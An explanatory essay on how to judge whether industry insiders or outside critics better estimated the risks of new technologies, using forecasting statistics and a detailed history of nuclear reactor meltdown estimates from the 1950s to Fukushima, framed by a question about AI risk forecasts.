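# Insiders, outsiders and new technological dangers: who judged the risks better, and what it means for AI

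## How can anyone tell who was right about a danger that had never occurred?

For most technologies, people can estimate the chance of disaster by counting past ones. Insurers know roughly how often ships sink and warehouses burn because they have centuries of records. A new technology has no such record. When engineers proposed the first large nuclear reactors, when biologists first moved genes between species, and when physicists planned more powerful particle colliders, nobody had seen the accident that people feared. Builders and outsiders often gave very different odds, and a government or a laboratory director had to decide whom to believe. The same choice has now come up with artificial intelligence. In one study by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried domain experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly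 of skilled general forecasters put it at 0.12%.

An *insider* works on the technology, or for a body that builds or promotes it. An *outside specialist* has relevant technical training but does not work on the technology. A *generalist* judges risk without special training in the field. Generalists include lawyers, campaigners, professional forecasters and *superforecasters*, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments.

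The labels "insider" and "outsider" combine three separate things: knowledge of the field, a stake in going ahead, and general skill at forecasting. A reactor designer knows a great deal about pumps and valves, earns a living from reactor orders, and may never have made a numerical forecast that anyone checked. After she retires, she still has the knowledge but has lost most of the stake. Campaigners also have a stake, usually in stopping the technology. A superforecaster has practice with probabilities but may know little about the technology. If insiders judged a danger badly, the remedy therefore depends on the reason. If their stake misled them, the remedy is to ask equally knowledgeable people who have nothing to gain. If they understood the technology but handled probabilities poorly, the remedy is to pair them with someone who handles probabilities well.

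### Calibration needs a sequence

The usual standard for judging probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If it rains on one of those days, a colleague who said 70% did better that day but may still be much worse over the year.

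A new kind of danger may have no obvious group of similar events to compare it with. Dawid (2014) describes this problem for complex events in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what a probability for a single case can mean. For example, a reactor of a new design could be grouped with all reactors, with reactors of its own type, or with large steam plants, and the accident rate may differ in each group. Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to some body of information, and that the concept remains philosophically troubled even where it is useful. Fischhoff (2003) raises a related difficulty in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. If someone claims that the chance of thermonuclear war during the 1960s was zero, or 7%, or 98.6%, Fischhoff asks, "who can prove him wrong?" Since no such war occurred, the only estimate we can rule out is 100%.

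Even a calibrated forecaster may be of little help. If one new technology in a hundred causes disaster, someone who gives each a 1% chance of doing so could be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone identify the dangerous one. Statisticians call the missing quality *sharpness*, the degree to which a forecaster commits to definite predictions.

Scoring people on questions that resolve quickly has so far not shown whose judgment to trust on the largest long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero between accuracy on 38 short-run questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophe.

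### How much one outcome can tell

A single outcome cannot show that anyone is calibrated, but it can be evidence for one person's estimate over another's. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability one person gave to the observed outcome divided by the probability the other gave to it.

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of disaster in a trial at one in a million, and a critic puts it at 5%. The trial passes safely. The engineer gave that result a probability of 0.999999 and the critic gave it 0.95, so the ratio is about 1.05 to 1 in the engineer's favour, which is almost no evidence. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply, so twenty safe outcomes give (0.999999 / 0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8 to 1. A single disaster gives 0.05 / 0.000001, or 50,000 to 1 in the critic's favour. The table also shows how each result should change the view of an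 onlooker who initially considers the two estimates equally likely to be right.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Onlooker's belief in the engineer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| One safe trial | 1.05 to 1 for the engineer | 51% |
| Twenty safe trials | 2.8 to 1 for the engineer | 74% |
| Fifty-nine safe trials | 21 to 1 for the engineer | 95% |
| One disaster | 50,000 to 1 for the critic | 0.002% |

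It would take about 211 safe trials to offset one disaster. This is the right way to treat someone who claims near-certainty, but it means that most of the history of a technology that rarely fails provides little evidence about who judged its risks better.

The ratio compares the two estimates but doesn't show whether either is accurate. If the true chance of disaster were 1% per trial, the critic's estimate would be five times too high and the engineer's ten thousand times too low. Yet twenty trials would pass without incident about 82% of the time, and the ratio would then favor the engineer.

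The trials must also be independent, which they often are not. The critic might say 5% because she sees a 5% chance that the accepted theory is wrong in a way that would make any trial fatal. The first safe trial then rules out most of what worried her, and the next nineteen add almost no evidence, so the ratio stays at 1.05 to 1 however many times the machine runs.

Statisticians' more elaborate scoring methods rest on the same comparison. The *logarithmic score* penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the gap between two people's scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, argue from a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson that tests using this plain score are the better way to compare forecasters, even when people care mainly about extreme events.

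### Why the score itself can mislead

The arithmetic works only if the estimates were written down beforehand, the outcome could have gone either way, and the scorer looks at every case. In the history of technology, each of these conditions regularly fails.

Knowing the outcome of an event distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how probable each of four endings had been. Some students read only the account, while others were also told, often falsely, that one of the endings had happened. Students who were not told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Across all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending 10.8 percentage points more likely on average when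 they were told it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Still, there is little downside to the precaution of using what people wrote before the event and distrusting what they or their opponents remembered afterwards.

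Examining forecasters only after something terrible has happened can also bias our judgment of them, even if we remember their forecasts correctly. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with one forecaster who used the available information perfectly and an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of the same forecasts. Over all the cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but on the most extreme 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). Judging forecasters on disasters alone therefore rewards people who always predict disaster, and a list of famous cases can have this bias. Judging forecasters after a disaster can also have serious consequences for them. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, over the protests of many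 scientists. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If a critic says that a design will fail, and the builders add a second cooling system and nothing fails, the critic looks like an alarmist. A reassuring estimate, in turn, can become false if it persuades people to drop the precautions that made it true.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the millennium bug, the fear that computers storing the year as two digits would break down on 1 January 2000. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, Peter de Jager, whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" helped to raise the alarm, recalls setting his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and switching it off. When he started it again ten minutes later, it gave the year as 1984. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and little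 went wrong. Meadows (2000), in a newspaper column written that January, rejected the "self-congratulatory" view that the repairs had averted a disaster, because countries that had done far less had also had few problems. She was right to compare places that heeded the warning with places that did not, but a country that spent nothing may still have been running software that somebody else had repaired. It would be better to ask people at the start for both the chance of disaster if nobody acts and the chance if the proposed precautions are taken, though few people in the historical record gave both.

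Many gave no number. "Negligible", "remote" and "a real possibility" are compatible with any outcome, and two people can use the same word for one in ten and one in a million. Some institutions have tried to fix the meanings. Dawid cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. The early debates about reactors and gene-splicing had no such definitions, so anyone scoring them has to translate words into ranges, and the choice of range can decide the result. Vagueness also protects speakers from being proved wrong. A commentary from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, mocks the millennium-bug prophets but credits them with a story specific enough to be disproved, which most predictors of doom take care to avoid.

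The last obstacle applies only to the very worst outcomes. If a disaster would leave nobody alive, anyone who looks back will find that it did not happen, whatever the odds were. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates it with a toy model. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption had an even chance of occurring over the past million years, and humanity had one chance in ten of surviving it. The histories that contain people today are those with no eruption (probability 0.5) and those with an eruption that people survived (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Survivors looking back would therefore have a 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, chance of finding an eruption in their past. The real chance was 50%, 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival falls towards zero, that ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that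 we should place no confidence in a safe history as evidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Some evidence avoids the bias. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom derive an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes with a method that accounts for the selection effect, so they do not treat Earth's survival as an ordinary observation. Others dispute that the bias exists. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this distorts estimates drawn from the historical record.

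The dispute matters more when the safety record is longer. After one trial of a new machine, the question is only whether survival counts as 1.05-to-1 evidence of safety or as no evidence, and a decision-maker can ignore the difference. The dispute could matter enormously for an argument that relies on billions of years of safe history. It hardly arises for reactor accidents and laboratory escapes short of extinction, because they leave plenty of witnesses.

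### What can still be checked

Four tests get past at least some of these difficulties, and they apply to reactors, microbes and colliders alike.

When a technology has been used many times, its *event rate* can be compared with the estimated risk. Even a record with no events is informative if it is long enough. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. If the risk were at that limit, *n* operations would pass without the complication only about one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Sixty trials without an event therefore put the limit at 5%, and supporting a claim of one in a million from experience alone would take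 three million.

The data can't show where below that limit the risk lies, so that judgment has to come from prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating that knowledge openly rather than using the upper limit to be safe, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when it is used in a further calculation: "It is better to be candid than conservative." For comparing rival forecasts, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between them at all; its simulations with an event probability of one in a thousand use between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that standard scores, even several together, cannot fully assess forecasts of extreme events, so a good general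 record does not establish that someone is reliable about rare and terrible ones.

*Precursors*, events that would have become accidents if one or more further things had failed, provide evidence about a danger before any disaster occurs. Suppose a plant has three safety systems, each of which fails once in a hundred demands, and an accident happens only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is one in a million per demand, and exactly two systems should fail together about three times in 10,000 demands. If there are thirty double failures in 10,000 demands instead, the accident estimate is very probably wrong, even if no accident has happened. The count must include plants that never had an accident. Investigators who search only the history of a plant that blew up will nearly always find near misses, but will not know whether other plants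 had just as many.

*Stated error bounds* make an estimate easier to prove wrong. An engineer who says "one in a million, give or take a factor of ten" has committed herself to a range from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. If better data later point to one in 5,000, she was overconfident, even if no accident has happened. Bounds can also make it possible to check calibration. A *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures can combine, contains dozens of smaller estimates for valves, pumps and operators. If each comes with a 90% range, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the rate later observed. A good result would support the figures for the parts, but it would be much weaker evidence that the analysts had thought of every way the parts could fail together.

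The *reasoning* can still be judged by whether it survived later scrutiny, which may reveal mechanisms that nobody had listed, assumptions that were false, or feared processes that were impossible. Scrutiny at the time is a weak substitute, because reviewers can approve every cause listed without noticing that one is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found this difficulty with a problem much simpler than a reactor. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. People were shown trees for a car that fails to start, with between four and eight branches, including one labelled "all other problems", and were quite insensitive to what had been left out. Omissions mostly come to light later, through an accident, a precursor or a sceptic with different training. Once an omission has been found, a safe outcome does little to vindicate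 the original estimate. An accident also does little to vindicate a critic who feared something physically impossible, if the accident had another cause.

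## How accurate were nuclear engineers about the chance of a meltdown?

Nuclear power has an unusually long record of written accident estimates. Engineers began making numerical estimates of reactor accidents in the 1950s, before any large commercial plant was running. The world's power reactors have since run for about 21,000 *reactor-years* (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

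The accident that most worried nuclear engineers is caused by leftover heat. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first a few per cent of the full-power level, which pumps must carry away. If the pumps fail for long enough, the fuel overheats. Harm to the fuel from overheating is called *core damage*, and a core melt is the severe form. A melt may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because most reactors sit inside a strong containment building, but a large release of radioactivity nearly always requires a melt.

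### The first estimates

In 1957 the US Congress was preparing a law on insurance for nuclear plants and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to find out. The worst case in Brookhaven's report, WASH-740, combined a sudden loss of cooling water with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the regulator's official historian (Wellock, 2021), describes how the Commission polled experts to put this alarming case in context. Based on their answers, it gave the accident a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. A safety committee had used the same figure in 1950, when it wrote that proof of one-in-a-million odds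 would dispel its worries about the government's reactors at Hanford.

Brookhaven updated the report in the mid-1960s, and this time the Commission wanted calculated probabilities. Planning Research Corporation, working from very limited operating data, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second calculation, which combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, gave a probability between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. Wellock points out that even at the highest of these probabilities, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

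Two accidents have since released large amounts of radioactivity, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. Two accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is a rate of one per 10,500. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the American experts of 1957 did not have in mind, halves the rate. Depending on whether Chernobyl is counted, the poll's estimate was too low by a factor of 50 to 100. The second calculation was too low by a factor of at least several thousand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the poll, which concerned a hypothetical worst case. Planning Research's figure was too high by a factor of 20 to 40, but the firm offered it as an upper limit, and the actual rate has been lower.

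The lowest estimates came from multiplying the chances that separate subsystems would fail. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 calculation by General Electric. The company estimated that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied these chances to get a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year. The result is right only if there is no risk of what engineers call *common-cause failure*, where a single problem disables more than one subsystem. That problem could be the loss of a shared power supply, a defective part that all three subsystems contain, or a mechanic misadjusting all three.

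### Would the control rods go in?

A dispute about emergency shutdown made the independence assumption explicit. In an emergency, a reactor's protection system drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Commission's safety advisory committee, warned that the system would fail about once in every thousand times it was needed, because an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect could disable all the redundant parts at once. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

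According to Wellock, General Electric put the chance of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor vendors argued that the event was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Commission, called the General Electric estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The Commission's regulatory staff used a figure of one in 1,000, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

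Both sides in the main dispute, the company and the regulatory staff, were insiders who understood reactors, yet their estimates differed by a factor of about 400 billion. The company's interest in selling reactors could explain the gap, and so could an honest but mistaken belief that the redundant parts would fail independently. The historical record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

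In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed twice within four days at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. The two redundant circuit breakers that should have released the control rods both stuck, in large part because of poor maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, the second time after about half a minute, and the fuel was not damaged. By then, American plants had run for roughly 700 reactor-years, with about ten shutdowns per plant each year, or some 7,000 demands on the shutdown system. Two failures in 7,000 is one in 3,500, a rate a few times lower than the regulatory staff's figure and within the range the other experts gave.

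Salem's failures count against the vendors' shared claim that such a failure was not credible, but they don't test General Electric's number, because Salem was a Westinghouse reactor. A General Electric plant came close to such a failure in June 1980, when 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama failed to go in fully, and operators needed about 15 minutes to insert the rest of the way. Water had collected in a drainage system that the affected rods shared, and a figure of one in 400 trillion leaves out shared causes of this kind.

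### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make a proper estimate. Sixty people, mostly staff of the Commission, its laboratories and its contractors, worked on it over three years at a cost of about four million dollars. After Congress broke up the Commission, the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant.

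Rasmussen's team wrote that earlier calculations using this method had generally produced failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience". To avoid this, they examined two real plants in great detail: Surry in Virginia, where the cooling water stays liquid under pressure, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where it boils in the reactor.

They used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and asks, in order, whether each safeguard then works. Every combination of answers is one accident sequence, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the branch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these figures for a sequence at Surry that begins with a loss of outside electricity:

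| Step in the sequence | Probability | Running product, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The outside grid stops supplying the plant | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| The auxiliary pumps that feed the steam generators also fail | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Nobody restores outside power within about an hour | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the end of this branch the core melts, about six times in a million reactor-years.

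A *fault tree* estimates the probability that a single safeguard fails by working backwards from the failure to its causes. The team's own example is a loss of electric power to all the safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on, so losing either one disables it. If each is missing with probability 0.001, the probability of losing power is almost exactly 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. One level down, alternating current is missing only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. If the grid were down with probability 0.02 and the diesels then failed with probability 0.05, multiplying the two would give the 0.001 used above. Analysts add probabilities where one failure is enough, multiply them where several failures must coincide, and continue downwards until they reach parts such as valves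 and relays, whose failure rates they know from experience.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive failures gives the right answer only if each one is calculated given the failures before it. Rasmussen's team did this in the table above. They put the chance of losing the auxiliary pumps at 4 × 10⁻⁵ with outside power on and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with it off, largely because one diesel generator at Surry served two reactors and could supply only one of them at a time. Treating the grid and the pumps as independent would have made the estimate almost four times too low.

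They also gave human error far more weight than earlier analysts had. They judged that, in some circumstances, an operator would fail to open a manual valve once in 100 attempts, whereas the valve itself would be stuck shut once in 10,000. Human error, testing and maintenance mattered in about half of the systems they examined. Common causes, many of them human, accounted for 68% of the estimated failure probability of the pressurised plant's system for recirculating spilled cooling water through the core. As a further check, the team assumed that groups of similar parts would all fail together, and found that this generally did not change the result much.

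The event trees contained about 130,000 possible sequences. The team used physical reasoning, such as that no electric pump runs without electricity, to cut those for the pressurised plant to about 650, then dropped the ones too improbable to affect the total, which left 78. The average across the two plants was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction, so its range ran from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

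The total surprised even the study team. In May 1973, before much of the fault-tree work was done, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a melt with serious health consequences. The Wellock history describes how the 1974 draft report, with an overall figure of one in 17,000, "broke the spell" of one in a million. The figures differ partly because the earlier one counted only melts that seriously harmed people's health, and most melts in the study harmed nobody. The final report still put an accident with ten or more early deaths at about one in three million. But detailed work had moved insiders towards a much higher estimate of the chance of a melt, at a time when their sponsor was hoping for reassurance.

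The weak spots of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study are visible in its own text. The study said that its event trees did "much to lay to rest" the habit of asking what-if questions, though a footnote limited the claim to failures that begin inside the plant. It treated large fires as unimportant. In March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a cable fire at Browns Ferry disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. A quick calculation afterwards put the chance of a meltdown caused by fire at about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a fifth of the chance from all other causes, and the team decided that this fell within the uncertainty of its existing estimate. The team also judged tidal waves to be "negligible risks" because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves that anyone expected.

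The failures at Salem later allowed a check on one of the study's smaller estimates. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of a failed shutdown in a pressurised-water plant at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Such plants made up about two-thirds of the American fleet and would have faced about the same share of the 7,000 demands, so two failures imply a rate about ten times higher than the estimate. If the two are counted as one because they had the same cause, the rate is still about five times higher.

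### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the reactor vessel held and little radioactivity escaped.

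The accident combined a small leak with operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major contributors four years earlier. Regulators had designed their rules around the sudden rupture of a large pipe. For Surry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a break between half an inch and two inches across was ten times as likely as a large one. It estimated that these small breaks would lead to a melt about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for large breaks and 10⁻⁷ for a rupture of the reactor vessel itself. General Electric deserves a little credit too, because Wellock records that it argued in the 1960s that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious.

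The study's estimate of the overall meltdown rate matched events less well. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing at least one was 2%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, written the same year at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, found the study's probabilities consistent with what had happened. But it tested the estimate for a small release of radioactivity, and nobody knew how much of the fuel had melted until inspections in the 1980s. WASH-1400 also had no category for a core that had half melted, because it assumed that every accident sequence ended in either a total melt or none.

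One early accident can distort a comparison. Suppose a critic had predicted in 1975 that a melt would happen once in 500 reactor-years. By 1979 American reactors had had one melt in 400 reactor-years, which was about 18 times more probable on the critic's figure than on Rasmussen's. Their total has since reached about 5,150 reactor-years without another melt, and that longer record is more than 500 times more probable on Rasmussen's figure than on the critic's.

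### Reading the near misses

Engineers who wanted more evidence than a single accident studied precursors, events that could lead to severe core damage. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed about 19,400 reports of faults at American plants from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. For each one, they estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, then added up these chances, so that ten events with a one-in-ten chance of core damage would count as one accident. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the estimate in WASH-1400. Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California accounted for most of this rate.

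The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities set up after Three Mile Island, disputed the result. It argued that the study gave too little credit to equipment and operators that could still have stopped these events from becoming accidents. Its own estimate was lower by a factor of ten or more.

The record since then supports the industry's figure as a forecast. American reactors have had no severe accidents since Three Mile Island, whereas they would have had between 8 and 21 if the 1982 rate had continued. The higher rate is harder to dismiss as a description of the 1970s, because regulators and utilities changed training, instruments and equipment after 1979. They did so partly in response to work of this kind, so the warning may have helped prevent the accidents it predicted. A precursor count also depends on how thoroughly plants report their faults. Rose and Sweeting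 (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, found that published lists contain about three and a half times as many incidents per reactor-year for the United States as for other countries, but could not tell whether American plants had more trouble or kept better records.

### The worldwide count

The worldwide record is larger than the American one, but it is hard to agree on which accidents to count. Raju lists core-damage accidents at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The expected number at the rate in WASH-1400 was 0.76.

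Rose and Sweeting count only four melts in 14,766 reactor-years to the end of 2011. They treat Fukushima as one accident and leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, but they include a 1967 fuel melt at a British plant near Dumfries that Raju omits. Their rate is one in 3,700 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. That interval excludes Rasmussen's central figure of one in 20,000 but includes the top of his range, one in 4,000.

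About 430 reactors have run in a typical year since Raju's count, which brings the world total to about 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. No further core melt has been reported. The last two columns of the table give the chance of seeing at least the observed number of melts if accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. The first uses the study's central estimate, and the second uses the top of its range.

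| What one counts | Melts | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, each reactor separately, to 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 | 4% |
| The same list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 0.76 | 1 in 7,000 | 19% |
| Rose and Sweeting's list, to 2011 | 4 | 14,766 | 0.74 | 0.7% | 50% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only, to late 2026 | 3 | about 21,000 | 1.05 | 9% | 90% |
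| United States only, to late 2026 | 1 | about 5,150 | 0.26 | 23% | 72% |

Raju says it is wrong to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed to the operating experience in the denominator. He is right about the average rate per reactor. But a single tsunami caused all three melts, and the calculation in the first row treats them as independent. It therefore greatly overstates how surprising the record is, and the second row is the fairer test. There is also a good case for leaving out the smaller melts. The one at Saint-Laurent in 1969, for example, involved 50 kilograms of fuel in a type of reactor quite unlike those Rasmussen studied.

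On the worldwide counts, the central estimate was too low by a factor of three to ten, though it is compatible with the American record alone. All but the count least favorable to the estimate fit comfortably with the upper end of the stated range, a far better result than any earlier insider estimate achieved.

A different way of counting gives a similar impression. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, built their own list of accidents because no authoritative public one existed. They used the international scale for nuclear events, on which level 7 is a major release. They found that in five randomly chosen years, the worldwide frequency of a level 7 accident was 14%, and the chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above was 67%. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, as WASH-1400 estimated,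 the world's reactors would have about a 10% chance of a core melt of any kind in five years. Most melts in WASH-1400 released far too little radioactivity to reach level 7.

Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and warned readers not to extend its figure beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because it expected reactors to become safer and the figure to prove too high. This limits what anyone can conclude from comparing the figure with the world's record. The team may well have been right about the United States after 1979, although 4,750 reactor-years without a meltdown can only rule out rates above about one in 1,600 reactor-years. Evidence of improvement elsewhere is mixed. Rose and Sweeting examined two lists of incidents of all kinds. In the longer list, the rate fell from about 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, but the shorter list showed no clear decline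 after the first few hundred reactor-years. Meltdowns are too rare to show a trend.

Later risk assessments of individual plants differed widely. In the American and German studies that Rose and Sweeting review, average melt rates range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The observed worldwide rate, one per 3,700 reactor-years (about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴), is near the top of that range.

### Fukushima and the newest reactors

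Fukushima exposed the method's old weakness on the largest scale so far. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators. Raju uses the generators to show what assuming independent failures would have implied. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail together would be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about one in 85 billion. If a wave high enough to flood the generators arrived once in 1,000 years, the true chance would be about 85 million times higher, and adding more generators in the same place would hardly change it.

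The three reactors that melted were General Electric boiling-water designs from the same family as Peach Bottom. Rasmussen's team had included the loss of both outside power and diesel generators among its sequences, so this path to a meltdown was already known. The team had underrated the risk of an outside event that could start the sequence, disable the backups and prevent repairs for days at several reactors at once.

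Raju mainly criticises later insider estimates. Areva, the French company that developed the EPR reactor, estimated its core-damage rate at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Westinghouse estimated 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. These rates are 70 to 500 times lower than the figure in WASH-1400. Raju started with no preference among possible accident rates, updated on the historical record, and found that even on assumptions favourable to the industry, the probability of a true rate of 10⁻⁷ or less was about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The low figures remained implausible even when Raju allowed safety to improve exponentially over time or to vary between regions.

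An engineer at one of these companies could object that the accidents happened at older reactors, and that the new designs address the failures that caused them. The AP1000, for example, can cool its core for days without electric pumps. The accident record can't rule out that a particular design is much safer, but the EPR and AP1000 have together run for well under 100 reactor-years. Supporting a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ from experience alone would take more than four million reactor-years. Until then, the figures depend on the analysts' claim to have found every important way the safeguards could fail together, and that part of the calculation proved the least reliable in 1966, 1975 and 2011.

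## Did the critics of nuclear power judge the risk better?

The people who doubted the industry's figures in the 1970s were a mixed group that included physicists with no commercial interest in reactors, campaigners who wanted the plants closed, insurers, and members of the public who answered surveys. Few of them stated a probability that anyone can now check. Many of their claims were about how many people an accident would kill, not how often accidents would happen, so the two need separate scores.

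### The physicists who gave no number

In the mid-1970s a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers spent a year studying reactor safety for the American Physical Society. Most worked outside the nuclear industry, so they come closest to being outside specialists. In their summary, reprinted in *Nuclear reactor safety* (Physics Today, July 1975), they found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents. They thought major accidents improbable but gave no probability, and they had no confidence in the absolute probabilities in the 1974 draft of WASH-1400, Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study.

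The critics were more definite about consequences. Starting from the same releases of radioactivity as the draft, they calculated substantially more contaminated land and more delayed cancers. Rasmussen's team then rebuilt its model of consequences. According to NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final study, the average number of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold and the area that people would have to leave rose tenfold, while the estimated chance of a core melt barely changed. The increases were mainly due to correcting the draft's figure for how fast weathering removes radioactive caesium.

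The Environmental Protection Agency also reviewed the draft. Its main technical objection was that the team had underrated failed shutdowns in boiling-water reactors, which it thought could as much as double the overall risk. The team partly agreed and raised its estimate of the chance that operators would fail to start a backup shutdown system from 3% to 10%. This tripled the estimated probability of the affected sequences but hardly changed the total. Outside review in 1975 therefore left the insiders' estimate of accident frequency almost unchanged.

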